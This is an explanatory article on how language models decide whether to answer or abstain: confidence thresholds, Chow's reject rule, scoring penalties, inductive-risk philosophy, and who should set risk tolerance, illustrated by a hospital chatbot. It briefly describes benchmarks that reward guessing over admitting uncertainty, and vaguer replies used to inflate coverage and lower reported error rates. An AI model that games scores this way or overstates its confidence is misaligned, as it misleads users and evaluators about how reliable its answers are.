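# Who should set the risk tolerance of an AI system's answers, and how it should be disclosed

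## Confidence thresholds and abstention: how a system decides whether to answer

A confidence threshold is the lowest estimated chance of being right at which an AI system gives an answer. Below the threshold, the system abstains by saying "I don't know" or suggesting that the person try somewhere else. Engineers worked out the basic rule in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. The rule now matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they answer almost any question fluently and some of their answers are false.

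A system that never states a falsehood is easy to build. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Most people would have little use for it. Improving accuracy would not remove the trade-off between usefulness and error, because some questions have no answer that any system could find. OpenAI's summary of the paper for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, gives this as the reason accuracy will never reach 100%. Somebody therefore has to decide how much chance of error to accept in return for an answer. This is the risk tolerance, and a confidence threshold expresses it as a number.

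### The terms, in a hospital

Suppose a hospital puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines, appointments and operations. The company that built the chatbot is the developer, or "provider" in the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. A woman who asks the chatbot whether her father can take ibuprofen with his blood thinner is the user. Her father, who has never seen the chatbot, is an affected person, someone who bears the consequences of an answer without having asked for it. A regulator, such as the authority that supervises medical devices, may set limits that the company and the hospital must follow. All of them except the father could in principle choose the confidence threshold.

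Confidence is the system's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. A language model does not display this estimate directly, so researchers extract it in various ways. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried several methods on open models, most of them small. In one, Moon asked each model, after it had answered, to state its probability of being correct. In another, Moon showed the model its answer in a fresh chat, asked whether it was correct, and measured how much probability the model assigned to each of the two options. The measurements from this second method are raw signals that become probabilities of being correct only after someone adjusts them against questions with known answers.

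The adjustment aims at calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often answers at that confidence are correct. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual example of a weather forecaster, taken from the statistician A. P. Dawid. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other value. A calibrated hospital chatbot is right about nine times in ten when its confidence is 0.9.

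Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. The error rate among answers is the share of those answers that are wrong, which can be much higher than the share of all questions answered wrongly. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, got 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered. Its coverage was therefore 36.8%, and 57% of its answers were wrong. The older o4-mini answered 97.4% of the questions, and 79% of its answers were wrong. A supplier could truthfully say that GPT-5-mini gets about one question in five wrong, or that more than half of its answers are wrong.

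### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, wanted machines to read characters that poor printing or electronic noise had spoiled. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957), the designer assigns a loss to each outcome in advance, and the best machine is the one with the lowest expected loss. Chow also gave an alternative that doesn't require assigning losses, in which the designer fixes the share of characters the machine rejects and minimises the error rate.

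Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in a second paper in January 1970. That July, Hellman and Raviv (1970) stated the result in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* much as textbooks would today. A classifier rejects a case if the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold t, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

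Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, abstaining carries a penalty of c, and a correct answer carries none. If the system is right with probability p, answering has an average penalty of 1 − p, which is lower than the penalty for abstaining when p is greater than 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the case in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the system should answer only when p is above 0.8. The decision is the same at 0.88 and 0.96 because both exceed that threshold.

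Nothing in the mathematics supplies c. In the abstract of the 1957 paper the weights are "preassigned", and someone has to do the assigning.

### One point, zero, or minus t/(1 − t)

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues adapts Chow's rule for use in questions to a chatbot. Their approach is based on exams with negative marking, such as several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose including a different marking scheme in the question: a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold.

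To see why this penalty produces that threshold, let p be the probability that the answer is correct. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

and the score for abstaining is 0. Answering pays when the expression is above zero. Multiplying it by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t. The two terms in pt cancel and leave p − t. So answering pays exactly when p is greater than t, and at p = t the choice makes no difference.

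For t = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5/0.5 = 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 0.9/0.1 = 9. (The preprint mistakenly lists 2 for t = 0.75; the 2026 version has 3.) At a threshold of 0.9, one error therefore cancels out nine correct answers. The penalty rises steeply as t approaches 1, reaching 99 points at t = 0.99.

This is Chow's rule on a different scale. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + t/(1 − t), which equals 1/(1 − t). At t = 0.9, an error loses ten times as many points as an abstention. Chow's c is the abstention loss divided by the error loss, which is 0.1 here, so 1 − c is 0.9, the same as t.

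Other scales are in use, so anyone comparing published scores has to check which one applies. In their 2026 experiments, Kalai and colleagues told the models that they would earn t points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, but reported the results on the penalty scale, where abstaining earns 0. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies the penalty scale by 1 − t, so at a threshold of 0.85 a correct answer earns 0.15 and an error loses 0.85. All three scales lead to the same decision about whether to answer.

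*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies the formula to software that turns clinical questions into database queries. It starts with a penalty λ for failure and derives the threshold from it, so the software withholds a result if the probability of success is below λ/(1 + λ). Failures include wrong answers and any answer to an unanswerable question. The method calibrates the probability first, because Chow's rule is optimal only when probabilities match actual success rates.

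That condition is hard to meet. A scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out, it does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of success. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below zero, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

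Frequent abstention also does not prove that a model is following the threshold. Moon counts a model as compliant only if it answers exactly when its own probability of being correct exceeds the threshold, t. Outsiders can easily check one consequence of this definition, which is that a model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9.

### A thousand questions

Suppose the hospital's chatbot receives 1,000 questions and is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence is 0.95 on 600 questions about visiting hours and common medicines, 0.7 on another 250, and 0.3 on the last 150, which concern unusual drug combinations.

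If the chatbot answers everything, the hospital should expect 30 errors in the first group, 75 in the second and 105 in the third, for a total of 210, or 21%. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the chatbot answers only the first group, with 30 expected errors in 600 answers, or 5%. This is lower than the 10% that a threshold of 0.9 might suggest, because the threshold sets the minimum confidence and every answer here is well above it.

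If the hospital's board instead allows up to 10% of answers to be wrong, the chatbot can answer more questions. Its first 600 answers contain 30 errors and the limit is 60, which leaves a margin of 30. Each extra answer from the 0.7 group adds 0.3 of an error on average and raises the limit by 0.1, so it reduces the margin by 0.2. The margin therefore covers 150 more answers, for a total of 750 answers with 75 errors, exactly 10%.

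The table adds a threshold of 0.5 and scores each policy under the three penalties.

| Policy | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 790 | 210 | 21% | 580 | 160 | −1,100 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 850 | 745 | 105 | 12.4% | 640 | 430 | −200 |
| At most 10% of answers wrong | 750 | 675 | 75 | 10% | 600 | 450 | 0 |
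| Threshold 0.9 | 600 | 570 | 30 | 5% | 540 | 480 | 300 |

With a penalty of 1, the threshold of 0.5 scores best. With a penalty of 9, the board's 10% limit scores zero, because the 150 extra answers it allows include 45 errors and lose the 300 points that the first 600 answers earned. If the board thinks one error cancels nine correct answers, running the chatbot under this limit is no better than switching it off.

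These figures assume that the stated confidences are calibrated. If answers given a confidence of 0.95 were right only 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.9 would still let all 600 through, but 120 would be wrong instead of 30. Calibration alone is not enough. A chatbot that gave a confidence of 0.79 on all 1,000 questions would be calibrated, since 790 of its answers would be correct, but its scores would not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Any threshold would let through either all the answers or none.

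### "90% sure of each answer" and "10% of answers wrong"

Only one of the two settings implies the other. If every answer has at least a 90% chance of being correct, then at least 90% of answers are correct on average. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows this step. But an average of 90% does not guarantee a 90% chance for each answer. Under the board's limit, the hospital keeps its promise even though 150 people receive an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong.

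A limit on average error can also treat like cases differently. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best policy under such a limit is still a threshold, with a random draw for cases that fall exactly on it. In the hospital, the threshold is 0.7, and the system answers 150 of the 250 questions at that level, chosen at random. One patient can therefore get an answer while another, whose question is equally uncertain, gets "I don't know". Such ties are rare when confidence varies smoothly, but the threshold still falls wherever the allowance for errors runs out.

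Which questions the chatbot can answer under the 10% limit depends on what other people ask. Suppose the number of easy questions doubles to 1,200 and nothing else changes. The chatbot can then stay within the limit while answering all 250 questions in the middle group and 16 from the bottom group, where it is more likely to be wrong than right. Under a confidence threshold of 0.9, it would still respond to those 16 questions with "I don't know".

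An average still has advantages. Anyone with the correct answers can check it by counting, and formal guarantees usually concern averages. A threshold based on costs also requires someone to weigh an abstention against an error, which Franc and colleagues note is difficult when the two are measured in different units. In the hospital, that could mean comparing ten minutes of a nurse's time with a patient's internal bleeding. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) sorts methods by whether the person in charge must set the costs, the coverage, or the error rate among answers in advance. Coverage is the natural choice when staff time is the constraint. If the nurses can take 300 of the 1,000 questions, the chatbot answers the 700 it is most confident about and makes 60 errors, a rate of 8.6%.

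Even researchers conflate the two settings. He and colleagues define their goal as an average accuracy of at least p among answered questions, but then reward the model for answering exactly when its chance of being correct on a question exceeds p. At p = 0.9, the hospital's chatbot could give 750 answers and still meet the goal, while the reward favours giving 600. The confusion is harmless here because the stricter behaviour also meets the looser goal. It matters more when a patient reads "90% accurate" and assumes the figure describes the particular answer on the screen.

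### Cut-offs, refusals and catastrophic risk

A decision cut-off is the predicted probability of an event, such as a loan default or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), above which someone acts. Raising it means fewer false alarms and more missed cases. A confidence threshold determines whether the system answers, so raising it reduces wrong answers but leaves more questions unanswered. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of sepsis at 15%. The answer "no" to "does this patient have sepsis?" is then 85% likely to be correct, which passes a confidence threshold of 0.8. A ward that sends a doctor whenever the risk exceeds 10% would still send one to this patient.

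A system may also decline to answer because a request is harmful, regardless of how confident it is. If someone asks the hospital's chatbot how much of a drug would kill a relative, it should decline even if its confidence is 0.99, and lowering the threshold should not change that. A hospital that counts these refusals as abstentions will overestimate how often its chatbot is unsure.

AI companies and governments also use "risk tolerance" to mean a limit on catastrophic harm, such as how likely a new model may be to help someone build a biological weapon before its developer has to withhold it. Such a limit governs a decision about a whole model, and counting wrong answers in a sample of a thousand can't test it, because the aim is that the event never happens.

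### A vague but true answer

A patient asks a chatbot how many hours before an operation to stop eating. Its best specific answer is "six hours", but its confidence in that answer is 0.7, below the threshold of 0.9. It could abstain, or it could reply "several hours", which is less specific but almost certainly true. Kalai and colleagues similarly contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date.

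Whether "several hours" counts as an answer depends on how it is marked. With a penalty of 9 for wrong answers, it could score 1 if marked correct, 0 if marked as an abstention, or −9 if marked wrong. Moon marked replies with a language model, which judged from the content whether a reply had attempted the question, and with a simple program, which looked for the accepted answer and for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. "Several hours" contains neither, so a program like that would mark it wrong. On 60 replies where the two markers disagreed, the language model matched Moon's separately settled labels 86.7% of the time, and the program matched them 10.0% of the time. Judging content is clearly better, though it still requires a judgement about what counts as abstaining.

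The usefulness of an answer also depends on the patient. If a system says to fast for "several hours" before surgery, a patient on the way to an early operation knows to skip breakfast. Another patient may take it to mean three hours, eat too close to the operation, and have it postponed. That patient would have been better off if the system had said "I don't know" and they had called the ward.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful response in which it is at least t confident. On that reading, a higher threshold often leads the model to give a less specific answer where a strict rule would make it abstain. This also gives developers an easy way to make a system look good, since vaguer replies raise coverage and lower the error rate at the same time. A chatbot can also hedge by saying "probably six hours, but check with the ward", which gives the patient a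 specific claim with a warning, although the model's confidence is 0.7, below the threshold. Neither vague nor hedged replies fit the division into correct, incorrect and abstain, which Kalai and colleagues call deliberately simple. A hospital that sets a threshold of 0.9 still has to decide whether to allow such replies.

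## Why a threshold depends on whose costs count

Chow's rule turns costs into a threshold, but somebody has to supply the costs. Philosophers of science faced the same problem in the 1950s, when they asked how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis. Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

### The argument from inductive risk

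Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued as follows:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in an ethical sense.
4. Accepting a hypothesis therefore involves a value judgement.

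Rudner's examples come from factory quality control. People should demand a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill someone. They need less confidence to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. A scientist who demanded the same confidence for both would be choosing to accept the same risk of a fatal mistake as of a defective buckle.

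Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, whether or not scientists notice themselves making it. Likewise, a developer whose chatbot answers every question has in effect set the confidence threshold at zero, even if nobody at the company discussed it.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) applies the argument to rat studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to excessive regulation, which costs industry money, while missed effects lead to weak regulation, which harms public health. Larger experiments would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

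In Douglas's view, values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but wanting a hypothesis to be true is never evidence for it. By the same reasoning, a company that wants its chatbot to answer more questions can argue openly for a lower threshold, but it shouldn't inflate the chatbot's stated confidence to get the same result.

### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The batch is probably safe, but whether it is safe enough depends on its use. A physician may want it for children and a veterinarian for pet monkeys, and the same probability could justify injecting the monkeys but not the children. If the laboratory applied the strictest standard to everyone,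 the veterinarian would reject vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the laboratory should either give both of them the probability and let them decide, or make a separate decision for each use.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.8 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that the difficulties with this view "may be fatal". His answer works better for private beliefs than for published figures. A person can be 80% sure of something without accepting any claim about probabilities, but a company that prints "80%" beside an answer has decided that its calibration tests were good enough.

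Value judgements can also enter before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas describes a dioxin study by Dow Chemical in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times. At the middle dose, they counted tumours in 20 of 50 rats in 1978, 27 in 1980 and 9 in 1990. Pathologists had adopted a new classification system before the last count, which may explain part of the drop. Even with that system, the seven experts disagreed about some slides and decided by majority vote. An expert who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer. After the 1990 count, the state of Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation. A chatbot's confidence similarly depends on which borderline answers the developer counted as correct during calibration.

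Another difficulty is that many people need a yes or no. Jeffrey observed that a skater can be fairly sure the ice will hold but can't fall in only partway. Similarly, a man on a blood thinner either takes the ibuprofen or doesn't. His daughter would need to know how dangerous a bleed is to use a figure of 80%, and she may have asked the chatbot because she didn't know. Douglas adds that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so a mistaken statement can do damage even if the scientist meant to leave the decision to others. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but maintains that science advisers must make value judgements for "deep-seated pragmatic reasons".

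Jeffrey's advice still has a clear benefit for a chatbot, because it leaves the largest judgement, how bad a bleed would be compared with untreated pain, to someone closer to the patient. The developer makes the smaller judgements about marking and calibration, and somebody still has to choose a threshold for a reader who can't use a number.

### Adding a cost for not answering

Getting no answer can also do harm. Let B be the benefit of a correct answer, C the cost of an error and A the cost of no answer. If the system's confidence is p, answering has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C, while abstaining has a value of −A. Answering is better when

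pB − (1 − p)C > −A

Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + C) > C − A, so the system should answer when

p > (C − A)/(B + C)

Chow's rule is the case where B = 0, C = 1 and A = c, which gives a threshold of 1 − c.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and an error is worth −9. If abstaining is worth 0, the threshold for answering is 0.9. The threshold falls to 0.7 if abstaining is worth −2.

Two people can rightly want different thresholds for the same question. Two women might ask the hospital's chatbot about ibuprofen and a blood thinner, one on a weekday afternoon when she can easily phone a pharmacist, the other on a Sunday night with her father in pain and nobody to call. A wrong answer would be equally bad for both families, and the chatbot's confidence is 0.8. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −9, the expected value of answering is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 in both cases. For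 the first family, "I don't know" has a value of 0, so it is better than answering. For the second, its value is −2, so answering is better despite the risk.

A threshold serves no purpose in two extreme cases. If getting no answer is as bad as getting a wrong one, the threshold is zero and the system should always answer. If "I don't know" does more good than a correct answer, perhaps because it sends people to a doctor who finds something more serious, A is negative, the threshold exceeds 1, and the system should never answer.

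Doubling A, B and C leaves the threshold unchanged, so each family can work out its own threshold without comparing its losses with anyone else's. But a hospital that uses one setting for everybody has to make that comparison. If it compromises on 0.8, the first family gets some answers it would be better off without, and the second misses some that it needs.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, calculate how much a shared decision cut-off can worsen results. They measure regret, the gap between the expected result of a decision and that of the best decision given the true probability. For example, two equally large groups of patients may have an illness, but the treatment affects one group worse than the other. The first group should have it when the chance of illness exceeds 10%, and the second only when it exceeds 90%.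 On a scale where perfect health is 1 and a state no better than death is 0, a shared cut-off of 50% has a maximum regret of 0.4. Always treating the first group and never treating the second, which requires no predictions, has a maximum regret of 0.1. In this set-up, the shared cut-off has a higher maximum regret than ignoring the predictions only if the groups' ideal cut-offs are below 25% and above 75%.

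Telling a language model the costs does not ensure that it acts on them. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for errors and found that several leading models almost never abstained, even when the penalties were so extreme that the best policy was to abstain often. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested a month later did abstain more as the threshold rose, though not enough. If a model's confidence is well calibrated, a developer can avoid this problem by having a separate program compare that confidence with the threshold.

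### Which costs go into the formula

Suppose the hospital counts only its own expenses. A correct answer costs it nothing, an unanswered question costs 1 in nurses' time, and an error costs 2 on average in complaints. The threshold is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5. If the hospital also counts an average loss of 8 to the patient from each error, the average cost of an error, C, rises to 10 and the threshold becomes (10 − 1)/10, or 0.9, even though the chatbot and the questions are the same.

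Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, makes a similar point about judges who use a risk score to decide whom to detain before trial, and calls their cut-offs "value-laden". In the simplest model, the cut-off is the harm of a needless detention divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of a mistaken release. The worse it is to detain someone needlessly, the higher the cut-off should be.

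Detention can also hurt the defendant's family and community, and a mistaken release can hurt strangers. Long leaves open which of these harms a court may count when it sets cut-offs for different groups. Counting every consequence raises problems, and Long asks whether a court could then detain irritating people more readily because fewer people would miss them. Long also argues that if detention harms members of one group more, fairness may even require a different cut-off for that group. Adding up expected costs is only one ethical approach, Long warns, since needless detention arguably violates a right, and philosophers disagree about how to weigh the risk of violating one.

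Common ways of testing AI systems can hide these choices. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that ranking yes-or-no classifiers by accuracy amounts to assuming that both kinds of error are equally bad. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer can lead to death, and a false alarm can lead to needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. On their cost model, using accuracy implies that erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death, and ignores that patients weigh the two differently.

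The assumption is widespread. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. They recommend averaging a classifier's performance over the range of cut-offs that experts consider plausible, such as 5% to 20%. This average would suit a developer who sells the same system to many hospitals and doesn't know their costs.

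### When the probability is uncertain too

Reporting the probability and leaving the decision to others works well if the probability is right. Dominitz and Manski prove that, with a correct prediction model, researchers can estimate probabilities without knowing the decision-maker's values and lose nothing by doing so, which they call "costless separation". This generally fails when the model is misspecified, meaning that it can't represent the true probabilities, because the best cut-off may then depend on the model's errors as well as on the costs.

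If the hospital's chatbot is overconfident, the threshold that fits the hospital's costs will let through answers the chatbot should withhold. The hospital then needs a higher threshold or a recalibrated chatbot, but it will know this only if someone has tested the chatbot and passed on the results.

Sometimes tests can only narrow the probability to a range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, criticises Rudner and Hempel for assuming that scientists must accept or reject a hypothesis. A decision-maker can instead keep several possibilities open and choose an action that does reasonably well across them. Manski describes three rules for this, which can lead to different choices.

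The family on Sunday night has a threshold of 0.7. Suppose that answers like the one they need are right between 60% and 90% of the time. Under the maximin rule, the chatbot should choose the option with the best worst case. At 60%, answering has a value of −3 and abstaining −2, so it should abstain. Under the minimax-regret rule, it should choose the option whose largest possible loss, compared with the better option, is smallest. Answering loses 1 if the true figure is 60%, while abstaining loses 2 if it is 90%, so the chatbot should answer. Under the remaining rule, the decision-maker assigns probabilities to the possible figures and maximises expected value. If they treat every figure in the range as equally likely, the average is 75%, which is above the threshold, so the chatbot should again answer.

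The family's costs are the same under all three rules, so choosing among the rules requires a separate judgement about how cautious to be. Jeffrey objected that a worst-case rule assumes the world is as bad as it could be for whoever uses it, but he accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise. A hospital that picks the rule is deciding how much risk to take with somebody else's health, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a principle for such decisions.

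### Who should choose

Even if every threshold reflects value judgements, the person who applies it need not be the one who makes them. A laboratory can test vaccines to a standard set by a parliament. Manski quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's view that economists may study the consequences of value judgements "whether or not they are shared by the theorist". A developer can likewise set a chatbot's threshold using a hospital's values or a patient's. Deciding whose values to use requires other criteria. Four plausible ones are expertise, who bears the loss, consent and accountability.

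Expertise doesn't settle who should set the threshold, because different people know different things. The developer knows how often answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right, and the hospital's pharmacist knows how often the two drugs cause a serious bleed. Neither knows how much pain the father is in or whether his family can reach a doctor tonight. Knowing the risks also doesn't entitle the pharmacist to decide how much risk is worth taking to relieve the father's pain.

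If whoever bears the loss should choose the threshold, someone who asks about their own headache should set their own. In the blood thinner case, the choice would belong to the father, who has never seen the chatbot. The criterion is also harder to apply when the losses fall on several people. When the chatbot answers "I don't know", nurses take the calls that follow, and other patients wait longer.

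Consent can make it acceptable for someone else to choose. The father could tell his daughter to follow the chatbot's advice, much as patients leave many decisions to a surgeon. But he would need to understand roughly what he was agreeing to and have a realistic alternative. He can't learn from a notice that "answers may be wrong" whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.9. And if only his daughter accepts the notice, her acceptance does not count as his consent.

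Accountability is a reason to let the threshold be chosen by an organisation that has to explain its choice, can correct it and can compensate people for harm. The hospital can check thousands of answers and discover that one in five is wrong, while the daughter sees only one answer. But accountability can make the hospital too cautious, because a patient who bleeds after a wrong answer has an obvious complaint, while one who spends the night in pain after "I don't know" may never think of blaming the chatbot.

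On Sunday night, these criteria conflict. If the hospital lets the daughter lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, the person deciding can see how much her father is suffering, but he still bears a risk he hasn't agreed to. If the answer is wrong, the hospital can also point out that she chose the setting.

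## Thresholds set by the developer

A hospital that buys a chatbot gets a system that already tends to answer or to abstain. Much of that tendency comes from training, and a developer can set it without writing down a threshold.

### How a training penalty sets a threshold

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. With the exam marking described earlier (1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know"), any fixed penalty for errors implies a threshold:

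threshold = penalty/(1 + penalty)

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, chose a penalty of 1, which implies a threshold of 0.5. Their model wrote a group of responses to each question, and training compared each response's reward with the group's average. In one version, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earned −1, so training favored neither in groups that contained only those two, and the model almost stopped abstaining. When "I don't know" earned 0 instead, its reward was above the average in such groups, and it became more common there but less common in groups that included a correct answer.

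The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and the test was CRAG, a set of factual questions for which the model also received search results. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% of the questions before training to 19.4% afterwards, and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. If the reward for abstaining is r, answering has the higher expected reward when p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2. The table shows their results with these implied thresholds added.

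| Reward for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 31.8% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 25.5% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 23.8% |

The model seems to roughly follow the implied thresholds. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 removed 6.1 percentage points of correct answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. About 63% of the answers lost were therefore correct, as expected for answers with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.75. The fit is worse at lower thresholds, where only 13% of the answers lost were correct.

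Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining strikes the best balance. But they judged balance by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, the same rule they used in training. If each abstention counts for half a point, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. They acknowledge that the weight on abstention should depend on where the model will be used. A developer selling one model to hospitals and quiz websites can't train it for both with a single penalty.

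A developer can also set a threshold by choosing which examples to train on. For comparison, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and taught a model to say "I don't know" only where all 256 were wrong. One correct answer in 256, or 0.4%, was enough for a question to count as one to answer. The resulting model still abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although the original model had solved 83.0% of them. The model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on 2.7%. A rule applied to one kind of question may therefore produce quite different behaviour on another.

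In the earlier hospital example, a developer's threshold of 0.5 would let through the 250 answers with a confidence of 0.7, of which 75 would be wrong. If the hospital wants a threshold of 0.9, it has to filter out those answers itself, which it can do only if the developer supplies a confidence figure with each answer.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular ones in 2025 and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of difficult academic questions, and SWE-bench, in which models repair software. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades responses from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than an answer rated fair that contains a falsehood.

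If an error and an abstention both score 0, the penalty for errors is 0, and so is the confidence threshold for answering. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. A developer who releases the higher-scoring version has chosen a threshold of 0, perhaps believing they were choosing the more accurate model.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a benchmark that does penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 questions about law, health, software and other fields. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, again a penalty of 1. Models were told to answer only if they were confident. A model that took "confident" to mean 90% sure would have lost points by abstaining too often, because the best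 threshold under this scoring is 50%. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaves out the questions that had become too easy. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on this version with 54, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

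The models' ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable 5.1 got 68% right, and its score of 46, which uses a penalty of 1, means it got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 ranks higher, by 68 to 59. With a penalty of 9, Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 18 and Fable 5.1 scores −130. Either model might have abstained more if its instructions had stated the higher penalty, but a hospital that uses the published score to choose between them accepts a penalty of 1.

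Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Of the questions a model did not get right, it is the share that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, and Jackson and colleagues classed it among the more reliable models. Yet it gave more wrong answers than right ones, getting 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong (26% of the remaining 84%).

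The company's overall ranking of models uses another rule. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of the ranking score and avoiding hallucinations makes up 5%. Under this rule, a model's best threshold depends on how it did on all the other questions, and a correct answer can lower its score. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, the same proportions as Fable 5.1, and answers "I don't know" to the other 10. If it replaces one "I don't know" with a correct answer, its accuracy rises by 1 point, which adds 0.10 to the ranking score. But its hallucination rate goes from 22/32 to 22/31, a rise of 2.2 points, which subtracts 0.11, so the score falls by about 0.01.

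Developers do not have to follow any of these scoring rules. They can train with a different penalty and accept a lower place in the ranking, though they may lose customers as a result.

### Published rules of behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from May 2024, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also treats unhelpful caution as a real drawback.

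Neither text gives a threshold, and a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to calculate one. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and no answer is worth 0. OpenAI's ranking would then allow a wrong answer to be worth −0.1, which gives a threshold of 0.09, or −99, which gives a threshold of 0.99.

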